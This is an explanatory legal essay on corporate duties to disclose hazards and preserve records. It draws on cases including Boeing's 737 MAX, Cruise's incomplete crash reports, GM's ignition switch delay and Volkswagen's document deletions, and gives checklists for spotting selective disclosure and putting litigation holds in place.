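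The jury acquitted Forkner of all four counts on March 23, 2022, the fourth day of the trial. Jurors deliberated for less than two hours, or less than one according to Courthouse News. Forkner's lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change, that the FAA already knew about it, and that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat.

Forkner's acquittal is hard to reconcile with Boeing's admissions, although the two are legally compatible. Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department barred the company from contradicting the statement of facts, but its employees could still do so in their own cases. Jurors do not give reasons, and these jurors may have doubted Forkner's intent, the link to the airlines' money, or something else. An acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. Boeing's admissions are imperfect evidence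 too, because a company settling a case has its own reasons to accept an account that blames two employees. The agreement also stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, according to Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement*.

In the chat, Forkner attributed his explanation of the simulator's behavior to what an engineer "thinks is happening", which gives some support to the claim that he did not know about the change. That claim is harder to reconcile with the senior engineer's confirmation, if their conversation went as Boeing later accepted.

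The claim that the FAA knew is partly true, because Boeing had told the agency's airworthiness officials about the wider range. In Escobar, the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that the claimant broke a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. By analogy, one could argue that the range may not have been important to the FAA, since it approved the 737 MAX while some of its officials knew how widely MCAS could act.

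The analogy is weak because the officials who knew were not the ones who decided on training. Boeing admitted that the training group relied on the technical pilots for its information and that the technical pilots knew this. Information given to the airworthiness officials could not affect the training decision unless someone passed it on. The inspector general found that even those officials had incomplete information. It is also hard to argue that pilots had no use for the information. When the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' later challenges in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), it attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That explanation is too simple, given the flaws in the design, but it shows how much depended on training.

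The defense is stronger on the question of intent. Someone who knew that colleagues had told another FAA office about the change would have had little hope of keeping it secret, and might have assumed that the two groups shared information. However, this argument works for Forkner only if he knew about the change, which his lawyers denied. They could still argue both that he didn't know and that another FAA office had been told, because prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the change and that it mattered to the FAA.

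### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had specific instructions about what to report. NHTSA's 2021 standing order requires companies operating automated vehicles to report certain crashes within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and send further updates when they receive materially new information. The form requires a written account of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise.

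Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and published the findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, including some of those who briefed the officials. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", assuming officials would ask about what they saw. The software engineer Dan Luu has published detailed notes on the review, including a timeline of the day.

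| Time on October 3 | Recipient | What Cruise provided | Whether staff mentioned the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Transport adviser to San Francisco's mayor | Full video, reportedly with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, which froze or went black at key moments | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Full video, with connection problems | No |
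| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Written one-day report | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times, without problems | Not until officials saw it and asked |

The last meeting suggests that the plan could work if the video played. In the earlier meetings it did not play properly, and the staff still did not explain what it showed. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the review criticized employees who "remained silent" when they should have made sure regulators understood what they probably couldn't see. Staff also gave NHTSA a spoken summary of the crash that left out the dragging, which made the briefing misleading even if no one intended it to be.

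The written reports are easier to classify. The one-day and ten-day reports both described the crash but not what the car did after it first stopped. The paralegal who filed the ten-day report had not been told to add that the car dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA received its first complete written account on November 3, a month after the crash. Because the form asked for post-crash details, Cruise could not have used Safavian's argument that no rule required the missing fact. The reports were also half-truths, since a narrative that ends when the car first stops implies that nothing important happened next.

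Cruise could also have argued that NHTSA already knew, because the company had uploaded the full video to the agency about an hour before it filed the one-day report. Cruise still faced a penalty and a criminal charge. An official would have had to watch the video closely to learn what the report was supposed to state, and anyone who trusted the report would have had less reason to do so.

Cruise also failed to correct what it had told the public. Its press statement, issued just before 1 a.m. on October 3, blamed the other driver and did not mention the dragging. The review found that employees had not yet learned of the dragging at that point. Senior leaders knew by 6:45 a.m., but they decided not to change the statement or give journalists the full video. On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the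 dragging. Cruise responded in a blog post that it had proactively shared information with regulators, including the full video. The post did not mention the connection problems or that the DMV did not receive its own copy until October 13, after asking for it.

The review concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to government, among other things. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents, but they were working for Cruise and did not interview the officials. They found that staff did try to show the whole video and sent it to NHTSA the same day, but that one senior executive had wanted to open meetings with regulators by playing a four-second clip that showed only the other driver hitting the pedestrian.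 The review found no evidence that anyone played the clip in those meetings.

NHTSA settled first, in a September 2024 consent order. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for improving its crash reports, and regularly send the agency information about its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. It had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the omissions suggest that the incomplete account of the October 2 crash was not an isolated lapse.

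The criminal case led to a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024. Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors annually for three years. Prosecutors gave it credit for cooperating and for publishing the review.

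This admission appears to contradict the review's finding on intent. The two differ partly because the review relied heavily on the attempts to play the video in meetings, whereas the charge concerned the written report. The offense also covers intent to influence an investigation, and a company could have that intent if it left out the worst fact to keep attention on the other driver.

### Signs of selective disclosure

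These checks may help a regulator, or a company's own lawyers, to spot a misleading partial account:

1. Compare the account with the rule or form that called for it, item by item. A missing item is easier to prove than a misleading impression.
2. Find out who makes the decision and check what those people received. A fact that reached another office may never have reached them.
3. List what has changed since the last full briefing. Boeing's description of MCAS in June 2015 was out of date within a year.
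4. Check phrases that rely on an earlier understanding, such as "as agreed" or "as discussed", and find out whether everyone involved still has the same facts.
5. Notice where the detail runs out. Cruise told officials about the other driver's role but not about what its own car did after stopping.
6. Compare what the company told different audiences, including its own employees.
7. If the company relies on a video, a data file or a long attachment, ask it to state in words what the material shows.

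## Deciding when a known hazard must be reported

Silence about a hazard is unlawful only where a reporting duty applies, so it matters when that duty begins. If it begins when a company decides that its product is dangerous, the company can delay reporting by putting off the decision. General Motors did this for about 20 months with its faulty ignition switches.

### The five-day rule for vehicles

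Vehicle makers must report any defect "related to motor vehicle safety", meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The word "unreasonable" is open to argument, and carmakers have taken advantage of that. In 2005 GM staff tried to persuade NHTSA that defects that cause stalling do not always require a recall. The agency agreed that stalls were not necessarily a safety issue, according to the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015). NHTSA (2016) has since issued a bulletin on safety defects in automated driving technology.

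The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) sets out what the maker must then do:

1. Within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, it must send NHTSA a first report that names the company, identifies the affected vehicles, and describes the defect and the risk.
2. It must send the remaining details, such as the number of vehicles and the plan for repairs, within five working days of confirming them.
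3. If new information changes key details, it must amend the report within five working days.

A maker therefore cannot excuse a late report by saying that it was still gathering facts. In *FMVSR Interpretation*, Carter (1971) replied for NHTSA to International Harvester, a truck maker that had asked for 15 days to report because of the information it had to supply. The limit is still five days.

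The maker must also provide a chronology of the events behind its decision, including warranty claims and field reports with the dates it received them. This chronology can show that the maker reported late. GM first reported the ignition switch defect on February 7, 2014, and sent a more detailed chronology on February 24. Two days later, NHTSA opened an investigation into the timing of GM's report.

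### When a company counts as knowing

Under the regulation, the time limit for reporting starts when a defect "has been determined to be safety related". The statute refers to a maker that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it concerns safety. Read literally, both allow a company to put off reporting indefinitely by never deciding. A federal court in Washington rejected this reading in 1983, in another case against GM, holding that a maker cannot escape the duty to report by declining to reach its own conclusion.

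NHTSA went further in a consent order, counting the five days from when the maker "knew or should have known" of the defect. Lawyers call "should have known" constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats a company as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have told it. According to the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, O. Kevin Vincent, then the agency's chief counsel, warned in a speech that a maker could not delay a finding while a series of committees considered the problem. But a consent order is an agreement and a speech is not law, so a maker that went to court might win a narrower reading.

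The necessary knowledge is often divided among a company's employees. When NHTSA sets a penalty, it may treat the company as knowing everything its employees know, even if they never told each other or a decision-maker. This provision formally concerns the size of the penalty, not when the reporting deadline starts to run.

### Early-warning reports

A second set of reports does not depend on anyone deciding that a defect exists. Congress required these reports in the TREAD Act of 2000, after fatal crashes involving Firestone tires, many of them on Ford Explorers. NHTSA put the law into effect in 2002. Larger vehicle makers send the agency quarterly figures on claims of death, injury and property damage, along with consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. They must also supply copies of any message about a defect that they send to more than one dealer or owner, according to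 an NHTSA notice on the rule.

The system depends on what companies choose to write down and how they classify it. In 2005 GM sent its dealers a bulletin about the ignition switch, and a manager deliberately left out the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Dealers who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin. In a 2015 audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not verify whether the early-warning data were complete and accurate. That year Honda agreed to pay $70 million after failing to report 1,729 death or injury claims over 11 years, along with certain warranty claims.

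### What lateness costs

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil and Criminal Penalties*, as it stood in July 2026, a maker that misses the five-day deadline faces a penalty of up to $27,874 for each vehicle, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. The same cap applies to early-warning reporting failures, which NHTSA counts by the day.

The cap was $35 million when NHTSA penalized GM in 2014. The U.S. Department of Transportation urged Congress to raise it to $300 million, but Congress set it at $105 million in a 2015 transportation law. NHTSA (2016) wrote the new amounts into its regulations, and inflation adjustments account for the rest of the increase.

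At the current rates, a company reaches the cap with about 5,000 vehicles, so the maximum penalty for a late report is the same for five million cars as for 5,000. Without a cap, GM could have been fined about $15 billion in 2014, at $7,000 for each of the 2.19 million vehicles it recalled. The capped penalty came to about $16 per vehicle.

Missing the five-day deadline is not a crime in itself, but lying in the early-warning reports can be. Someone who lies to mislead NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured people can face up to 15 years in prison. Someone who did not know that the violation would lead to an accident that killed or seriously injured someone can avoid criminal liability by correcting the report within 30 days.

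### General Motors: 626 days

GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimeters to turn the ignition key out of the "run" position. An early version of the switch repeatedly fell short of this in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", approved the switch anyway. In the cars, a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine, the power steering and brakes, and the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from deploying.

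For several years the engineers who dealt with the switch treated it as a nuisance. They seem not to have realized that the airbags lost power too, although some GM employees had understood the general connection since 2001. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The table shows what happened as GM learned more and how many days remained at each point before it told NHTSA.

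| Date | Event | Days before GM's report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | A police report on a fatal Wisconsin crash suggests that the switch position kept the airbags from deploying | About 7 years |
| July 27, 2011 | GM lawyers press the product investigators to look into airbag failures in the Chevrolet Cobalt | 926 |
| Late March 2012 | Staff at a salvage yard measure the force needed to turn the keys, using fish scales from a bait shop; an engineer names the switch as a probable cause the next day | About 680 |
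| May 22, 2012 | A second salvage-yard study with better equipment confirms the low torque | 626 |
| October 22, 2012 | GM describes its recall process to NHTSA as methodical and efficient | 473 |
| April 30, 2013 | The switch engineer takes two switches apart and sees that the design had changed | 283 |
| June 22, 2013 | A 23-year-old man dies in Quebec in a Cobalt whose airbag did not deploy | 230 |
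| November 5, 2013 | The switch enters the formal recall process | 94 |
| January 31, 2014 | A committee of vice presidents decides on a recall | 7 |
| February 7, 2014 | GM reports the defect to NHTSA | 0 |

GM filed its report exactly five working days after the committee's decision, so it met the deadline if the count starts there. If the count starts at the second salvage-yard study, the report was due on May 30, 2012, and GM was more than 20 months late. Prosecutors also dated the company's knowledge to the spring of 2012. A stricter reading of "should have known" might start the count in 2007, when a police officer and researchers at Indiana University had each linked the switch to the airbags in the Wisconsin crash.

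GM caused some of the delay itself. Only cars built before late 2006 seemed to have the weak switch, and nobody on the investigation knew why. The switch engineer had ordered a stronger version in April 2006 without changing the part number, and in 2012 he denied having made any relevant change. A lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia exposed the difference by showing the engineer X-rays of two switches at a deposition. GM then hired an outside expert and paused its own investigation while he worked, although the engineer had already confirmed the change.

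Staff also wanted an affordable repair that would appeal to customers, enough parts in stock, and a full explanation to give NHTSA. These are sensible to want before repairing two million cars, but a company can file the first report without them. Under NHTSA's May 2014 consent order, GM may not delay a meeting on a possible recall on the grounds that it has yet to identify the precise cause or a remedy. Unlike most of GM's other commitments, this one continues after the order's three-year term.

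GM's procedures also made no individual responsible for telling NHTSA about a defect. The reporting duty fell on the company, and no employee, including the safety director, had authority to disclose a defect until the vice presidents had voted. The safety director and a senior safety lawyer both knew about the defective switch in 2012. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* reports that staff meanwhile kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process. When GM met NHTSA in November 2013, it presented a chart on which recall decisions took an average of 13 days once a problem entered the process, but the decision on the switch took 87 days.

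In the consent order, GM admitted that it had broken the five-day rule and agreed to pay the maximum $35 million penalty and to send NHTSA a monthly list, for a year, of every safety issue under consideration. The criminal case ended in September 2015 with a deferred prosecution agreement, a $900 million forfeiture and an independent monitor. Lateness alone was not a crime, so prosecutors charged GM under § 1001 with a scheme to conceal the defect. A concealment charge requires a duty to disclose, and prosecutors relied on the five-day rule for that duty. They added wire fraud because GM had certified the safety of used cars with the bad switch, and customers had bought about 800 of them. Preet Bharara, then the U.S. attorney in Manhattan, told reporters that his office applied the laws "as we find them, not as we wish they might be", Courthouse News reported.

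### Takata and Toyota

Takata's delay lasted longer and began with false data. Its employees started altering inflator test results in about 2000 and sent the altered results to carmakers, which used them to decide whether to buy the inflators. Honda began recalling cars with Takata inflators in November 2008. Takata filed a limited defect report in 2013 and accepted a far wider one, covering tens of millions of vehicles, in May 2015.

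A supplier whose part is in several makers' vehicles has its own duty to report, separate from the carmakers', so the airbag supplier Takata could not leave reporting to Honda. In a November 2015 consent order, which NHTSA amended in May 2016 as the recalls grew, Takata admitted that it had known of a defect and failed to report it in time. Takata pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, of which $850 million went to the carmakers it had defrauded, $125 million to people its airbags had injured, and $25 million to the government as a fine.

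After a crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009, Toyota recalled some models because floor mats could trap the accelerator, and assured the public that it had dealt with the root cause. It did not disclose that other models had the same problem, or that some pedals could stick. On September 29, 2009, Toyota sent distributors in 31 European countries repair instructions for the sticking pedal. It recalled the affected cars in the United States 114 days later, on January 21, 2010. NHTSA fined Toyota about $16.4 million, the maximum at the time. In March 2014 prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud over what it had told customers and NHTSA about cars that accelerated by themselves, and deferred the case in return for $1.2 billion.

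### Enforcement since 2014

Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that the agency had fined six vehicle makers a total of $124.5 million in the five years up to the GM order. In 2015, its settlements with Honda, Takata and Fiat Chrysler had a nominal total of $445 million. Some of these exceeded the $35 million cap because it applies to each related series of violations, and NHTSA treated the failures as several series. Companies also recalled about 64 million vehicles in 2014, roughly double the previous record, and GM was responsible for a large share. The rise could reflect fear of penalties, the publicity around GM or both, but it suggests that many makers had been slow to act on problems they already knew about.

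Announced penalties overstate what companies pay. Takata's 2015 order set a penalty of $200 million, but only $70 million was due outright, and the rest depended on the company's future conduct. In 2020, Hyundai and Kia agreed to $210 million, with about $81 million due up front, over late engine recalls covering 1.6 million vehicles. That case began with an engineer who later received a whistleblower award. In 2024, Ford agreed to $165 million, with $65 million due up front, over its slow recall of rearview cameras.

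Late filing remains a problem with newer kinds of report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported crashes involving its driver-assistance systems months after the crashes happened. The standing order generally required reports within days. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection. The penalties have also lost some of their value. In July 2026 the regulations still contained the amounts set in December 2024, although they call for an annual review.

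### How other regimes start the clock

Several American regulators and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have rules meant to stop companies from waiting for certainty before reporting. The table compares the rules' main features. The two nuclear rules are 10 CFR Part 21, which covers defects in safety-related parts, and 10 CFR § 50.9, which covers what plant operators tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

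| Regime | Trigger | Clock | Standard of knowledge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, Part 573 | Defect related to safety | 5 working days | Determination by the maker; NHTSA says knew or should have known | $27,874 per vehicle, up to $139.4 million per related series |
| Nuclear parts, Part 21 | Departure from specifications that could create a substantial safety hazard | Up to 60 days to evaluate; 2 days to notify the NRC once a responsible officer has been told | Information reasonably indicating a defect | $100,000 per violation per day, before inflation adjustments |
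| Nuclear plants, § 50.9 | Information with significant implications for public health and safety | 2 working days | Operator has identified the information as significant | As for Part 21 |
| Consumer products | Defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after normally no more than 10 working days of investigation | What a reasonable company would know after a prompt inquiry | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million per related series; prison for knowing and willful violations |
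| Chemicals, TSCA § 8(e) | Information reasonably supporting a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days under agency guidance | Any employee able to appreciate the information's significance | $37,500 per violation per day, before inflation adjustments |
| UK finance, Principle 11 | Anything of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice | Immediately for the most serious matters | Aware, or has information that reasonably suggests a problem | No fixed maximum |

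The consumer rule has the shortest deadline, but the Chinese manufacturer Gree still reported late. It knew by September 2012 that its dehumidifiers could catch fire and did not tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission for months. It paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. In 2021 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to report, two affiliates entered a deferred prosecution agreement, and the group agreed to pay $91 million. This was the first corporate criminal case under the consumer product law, which dates from 1972, and unlike in GM's case, the failure to report was itself the crime. Two executives were later convicted.

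A reporting duty can go unenforced for decades when the regulator has no other source of information, as happened with DuPont. According to the EPA, the company had evidence in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The agency received this information two decades later from a lawyer representing people who lived near a DuPont plant in West Virginia. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The TSCA standard of knowledge is among the strictest in the table, but the EPA could not enforce it without knowing that the evidence existed.

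Principle 11 is the broadest of these duties, and a company can break it without meaning to. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor fined Goldman Sachs's London arm £17.5 million for not mentioning that American authorities were investigating one of its mortgage deals. The regulator accepted that the bank had not meant to hide anything and blamed poor internal communication. Such an open-ended duty would be a doubtful basis for a criminal charge in the United States, where the Safavian court required a much more specific one. The broad duty suits a regulator that deals with the same firms regularly and can impose civil fines.

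### Whether reporting duties reward not looking

A company that tests a part and finds a fault must report it and pay for a recall, whereas a company that never runs the test may have nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analyzed this problem with a formal model in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, companies investigate more when they may keep bad results to themselves, because a bad result then does them no harm. Mandatory disclosure lets customers benefit from whatever companies know, but companies then choose to learn less, and either effect can be larger. The difference between the two rules disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, because ignorance then saves them no money.

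GM investigated and found the cause, but its staff put off the decision that would have started the reporting period. A constructive knowledge standard works well against that tactic because the company's own emails and test results show what it knew. It works less well when nobody ran the test, because the regulator would have to prove what a reasonable inquiry would have found, often without any documents from the company.

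A time limit on the investigation deals with more of the problem. GM's formal investigation had lasted 804 days when the switch entered the recall process, and no vehicle rule set a maximum. Part 21 gives a nuclear supplier 60 days to evaluate a suspect part, and a supplier that has not finished by then must send the NRC an interim report. NHTSA would have heard about the airbag failures in October 2011 on that timetable. The Part 21 process also starts when a part departs from its specifications, which an engineer can establish without judging whether the part is dangerous. GM's switch had failed its specification before the first car was sold. The drawback is that a small agency has to sort through more reports about harmless faults.

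A regulator can also ask how a company searched for hazards. In 2001 the NRC asked operators of certain reactors about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, deposits of boric acid had kept inspectors from seeing the whole lid, but the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, described its past inspections as more complete than they were. The NRC allowed the plant to run until February 2002, about six weeks longer than it had wanted. In March workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The company could not have reported a hole no one had seen, but § 50.9 also requires operators' statements to be complete and accurate in all material respects, so it could be punished for misdescribing its inspections. It paid an NRC fine of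 $5.45 million, then a record, and $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement in 2006.

Companies take less of a risk by looking for hazards if regulators give them credit for reporting early. NHTSA may take account of whether a manufacturer has set up procedures for prompt reporting, audited them and trained its staff. The EPA goes further for most environmental violations. It drops the punitive part of a civil penalty if a company finds the violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, but generally excludes violations that the company was already legally required to look for. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Credit therefore seems to work best when companies also face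 a real threat of being caught. Many of the violations reported under the policy concern paperwork, though, and a company might behave differently if a report would lead to a recall of two million cars.

Chemical companies have withheld more serious findings. In 1991 the EPA offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have reported under § 8(e). More than 100 companies signed up and submitted over 10,000 reports. They had done the research despite the reporting duty and then kept it to themselves, so withholding was plainly a large problem. The files could not show how many studies companies had decided not to run.

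## Preserving records once an inquiry is in view

GM's emails and test results helped prove that it had reported its ignition switch defect late, so a company that expects an investigation has a motive to delete such records. Even if no industry rule requires a company to keep its files, it can lose the right to discard them well before any agency contacts it.

### Three obstruction statutes

Three sections of the federal criminal code cover most destruction of evidence. Section 1519 applies earliest, even before an investigation exists. Section 1512 applies once someone foresees a formal proceeding, and § 1505 once an agency has opened one.

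Section 1519 of the US Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It also covers acts in "contemplation" of such a matter and carries up to 20 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, explains in its model jury instruction *Obstruction of Justice* that obstruction must be a substantial purpose but need not be the only or main one, and that the person need not know the matter is federal.

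Section 1512(c) makes it a crime to "corruptly" destroy or conceal a record to keep it out of an "official proceeding", and § 1512(b) covers persuading someone else to do so. Official proceedings include court cases, grand jury investigations and some agency proceedings. Some courts have required something more formal than a "mere investigation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024). The proceeding need not have started at the time of the offense. The meaning of "corruptly" is unsettled, but one court has described it as consciousness of wrongdoing.

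Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a proceeding already pending before a federal agency, usually with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It covers more than documents, so a misleading answer can also violate it.

### When the duty to keep records begins

These sections punish destroying records with a bad purpose but don't require a company to keep them, so a company that automatically deletes emails after 90 days to save money commits no offense. In practice, the company has to start preserving records when its people begin to expect an investigation, because prosecutors can then ask why they let the deletions continue. Civil courts impose a similar duty on anyone who can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act against a party that carelessly loses electronic records and impose much harsher sanctions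 if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Justia's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) gives the sequence of events. In late August 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened an informal inquiry into Enron. On October 9 Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day a partner urged staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, and said it would be "great" if the firm destroyed files under the policy the day before someone sued. The policy prohibited destroying related records when litigation was threatened. Managers repeated the reminder to follow the policy over the following weeks, and staff destroyed large numbers of documents. They were told to stop on November 9, the day after the SEC served its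 subpoenas.

A jury convicted Andersen under § 1512(b) of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Andersen was conscious of wrongdoing and had a particular official proceeding in mind. It also accepted that companies adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

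The Court did not find Andersen innocent, and Temple's note would have been strong evidence that the firm foresaw a proceeding. The decision also offers little protection to a company that copies Andersen today, because Congress had already responded to the shredding with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created §§ 1512(c) and 1519. The Ninth Circuit's elements for § 1519 include neither the word "corruptly" nor a link to a particular proceeding.

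The Supreme Court has since narrowed both of the newer offenses. John Yates, a fisherman, had tried to hide undersized fish, and prosecutors argued that a fish was a "tangible object" under § 1519. SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States* records a 5–4 judgment in his favor in 2015. Four of the five justices read the phrase to mean an object used to record or preserve information. The fifth, Samuel Alito, said it meant something similar to a record or document, according to the ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*. Section 1519 therefore probably applies to a manufacturer that throws away a test report, but not to one that throws away a defective part. Discarding the part could still fall under § 1512(c), which covers any "other object", if whoever discarded it foresaw an official proceeding.

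In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which arose from the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, prosecutors relied on a clause in § 1512(c) that punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. The US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the clause covers only impairing, or trying to impair, the availability or integrity of evidence and other things used in the proceeding. A company that merely stalls does not violate the clause, but a company that fabricates a test log might, since the decision's headnotes give creating false evidence as an example.

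Whether a failed deletion is a crime can depend on the statute. In a 2015 case, the Ninth Circuit upheld an acquittal under § 1519 because prosecutors had not proved that the defendant succeeded in deleting his emails. Moving them to a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealing them. Section 1512(c) expressly covers attempts, so failing to delete the emails would be a weaker defense under that section.

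### Volkswagen's deletions

After an employee revealed the cheating to California officials on August 19, 2015, Volkswagen's American lawyers drafted a hold notice, an instruction to keep every record relevant to a legal matter. On August 26 they sent the text to an in-house lawyer at the German headquarters, whom the Justice Department's statement of facts calls Attorney A. The American subsidiary issued its notice on August 28, but the parent company waited until September 1.

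Attorney A met engineers on August 27 and August 31, told them a hold was imminent and suggested that they check their documents. Several understood this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents.

The notice did not end the destruction. On the day it went out in Germany, at least two employees asked their counterparts at a Berlin engineering company, half-owned by Volkswagen, to delete files too. On September 3, when Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device, a senior supervisor obtained from a colleague's office a hard drive containing supervisors' emails, and he later asked his assistant to throw it away. On September 15, an employee asked what to do with new documents that might harm the company. Attorney A advised keeping new data on USB drives and saving only final versions to the company's system, if "necessary".

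*VW's $4.3BN Plea to Obstruction for Botched Litigation Hold*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, acknowledges that a lawyer who tells staff to check what records they have could mean well. Good intentions might help the lawyer, but they do little for the company. Volkswagen admitted that employees deleted files to protect both the company and themselves from legal consequences. That admission established intent and met the test for holding a company responsible for its employees' acts.

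Prosecutors charged the deletions as a separate felony under § 1512(c). That count carried a maximum fine of only $500,000, but the obstruction also added three points to Volkswagen's culpability score, raising it from 8 to 11. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the increase changed the multipliers on the base fine from 1.6 to 3.2 to a range of 2 to 4, and moved the bottom of the fine range from about $13.7 billion to $17.1 billion. At the lower figure, the same cooperation discount and $11 billion credit would have left almost nothing of the $2.8 billion fine. The parties negotiated the final figure, however, so prosecutors would probably have insisted on a substantial fine anyway.

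The deletions also failed to hide much. Volkswagen recovered many of the files forensically, and its lawyers reported the destruction to prosecutors, who counted both in its favor. The 2012 order to destroy a document about the software is harder to classify because no inquiry was under way. A prosecutor might still have argued that the supervisors who gave the order were obstructing the EPA's "proper administration" of its yearly certification process.

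### Kurt Mix's text messages

Kurt Mix, a BP drilling engineer, worked to stop the oil leak after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Prosecutors charged him in May 2012 with two counts of obstructing a grand jury investigation, for deleting two strings of text messages and three voicemails from his iPhone. They said the messages concerned BP's estimates of the spill's size. *Fifth Circuit Affirms Lower Court Ruling Granting Ropes Gray Client New Trial*, by Ropes & Gray, the law firm that defended him, describes the charges.

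In December 2013 a jury acquitted the former BP engineer on one count and convicted him on the other. The judge ordered a new trial in June 2014, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the order the following year. The jury's foreperson had heard outside information about the case in a courthouse elevator, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-BP Engineer Snags Retrial for Jury Problem*.

In November 2015, prosecutors dropped the obstruction charge, which carried up to 20 years in prison, and Mix pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of damaging a protected computer without authorization. He received six months of probation and 60 hours of community service, Energy Voice reported. His lawyers called the outcome a vindication and said the texts, exchanged with a friend and co-worker, were almost entirely personal.

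Mix's case is weak evidence that deleting texts is safe. The judge had rejected his argument that the evidence was insufficient, as Claims Journal's *Former BP Engineer Wins New Trial in Oil Spill Evidence Case* (2014) reported, and the conviction was overturned because of the jury's conduct. But the case does show how hard it can be to prove a corrupt purpose when one person deletes a few conversations that mix work with private life. In the Volkswagen case, by contrast, prosecutors could point to dozens of employees, a lawyer's warnings and a clear sequence of dates.

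### Putting a hold in place

These steps would have prevented most of the trouble at Volkswagen and Andersen:

1. Decide in advance what triggers a hold. A lawyer's note that an investigation is likely should be enough, as should a serious accident or a regulator's pointed question.
2. Stop automatic deletion and copy the files of the people most involved before announcing anything. Engineers who hear of a hold several days early have time to empty their folders.
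3. Send the notice to every affiliate at the same time, and write it in plain words. "Do not delete anything about diesel emissions" is much harder to misunderstand than "check your documents".
4. Include phones, personal accounts and chat services, and turn off disappearing messages. Staff often discuss a problem more frankly there than in formal reports.
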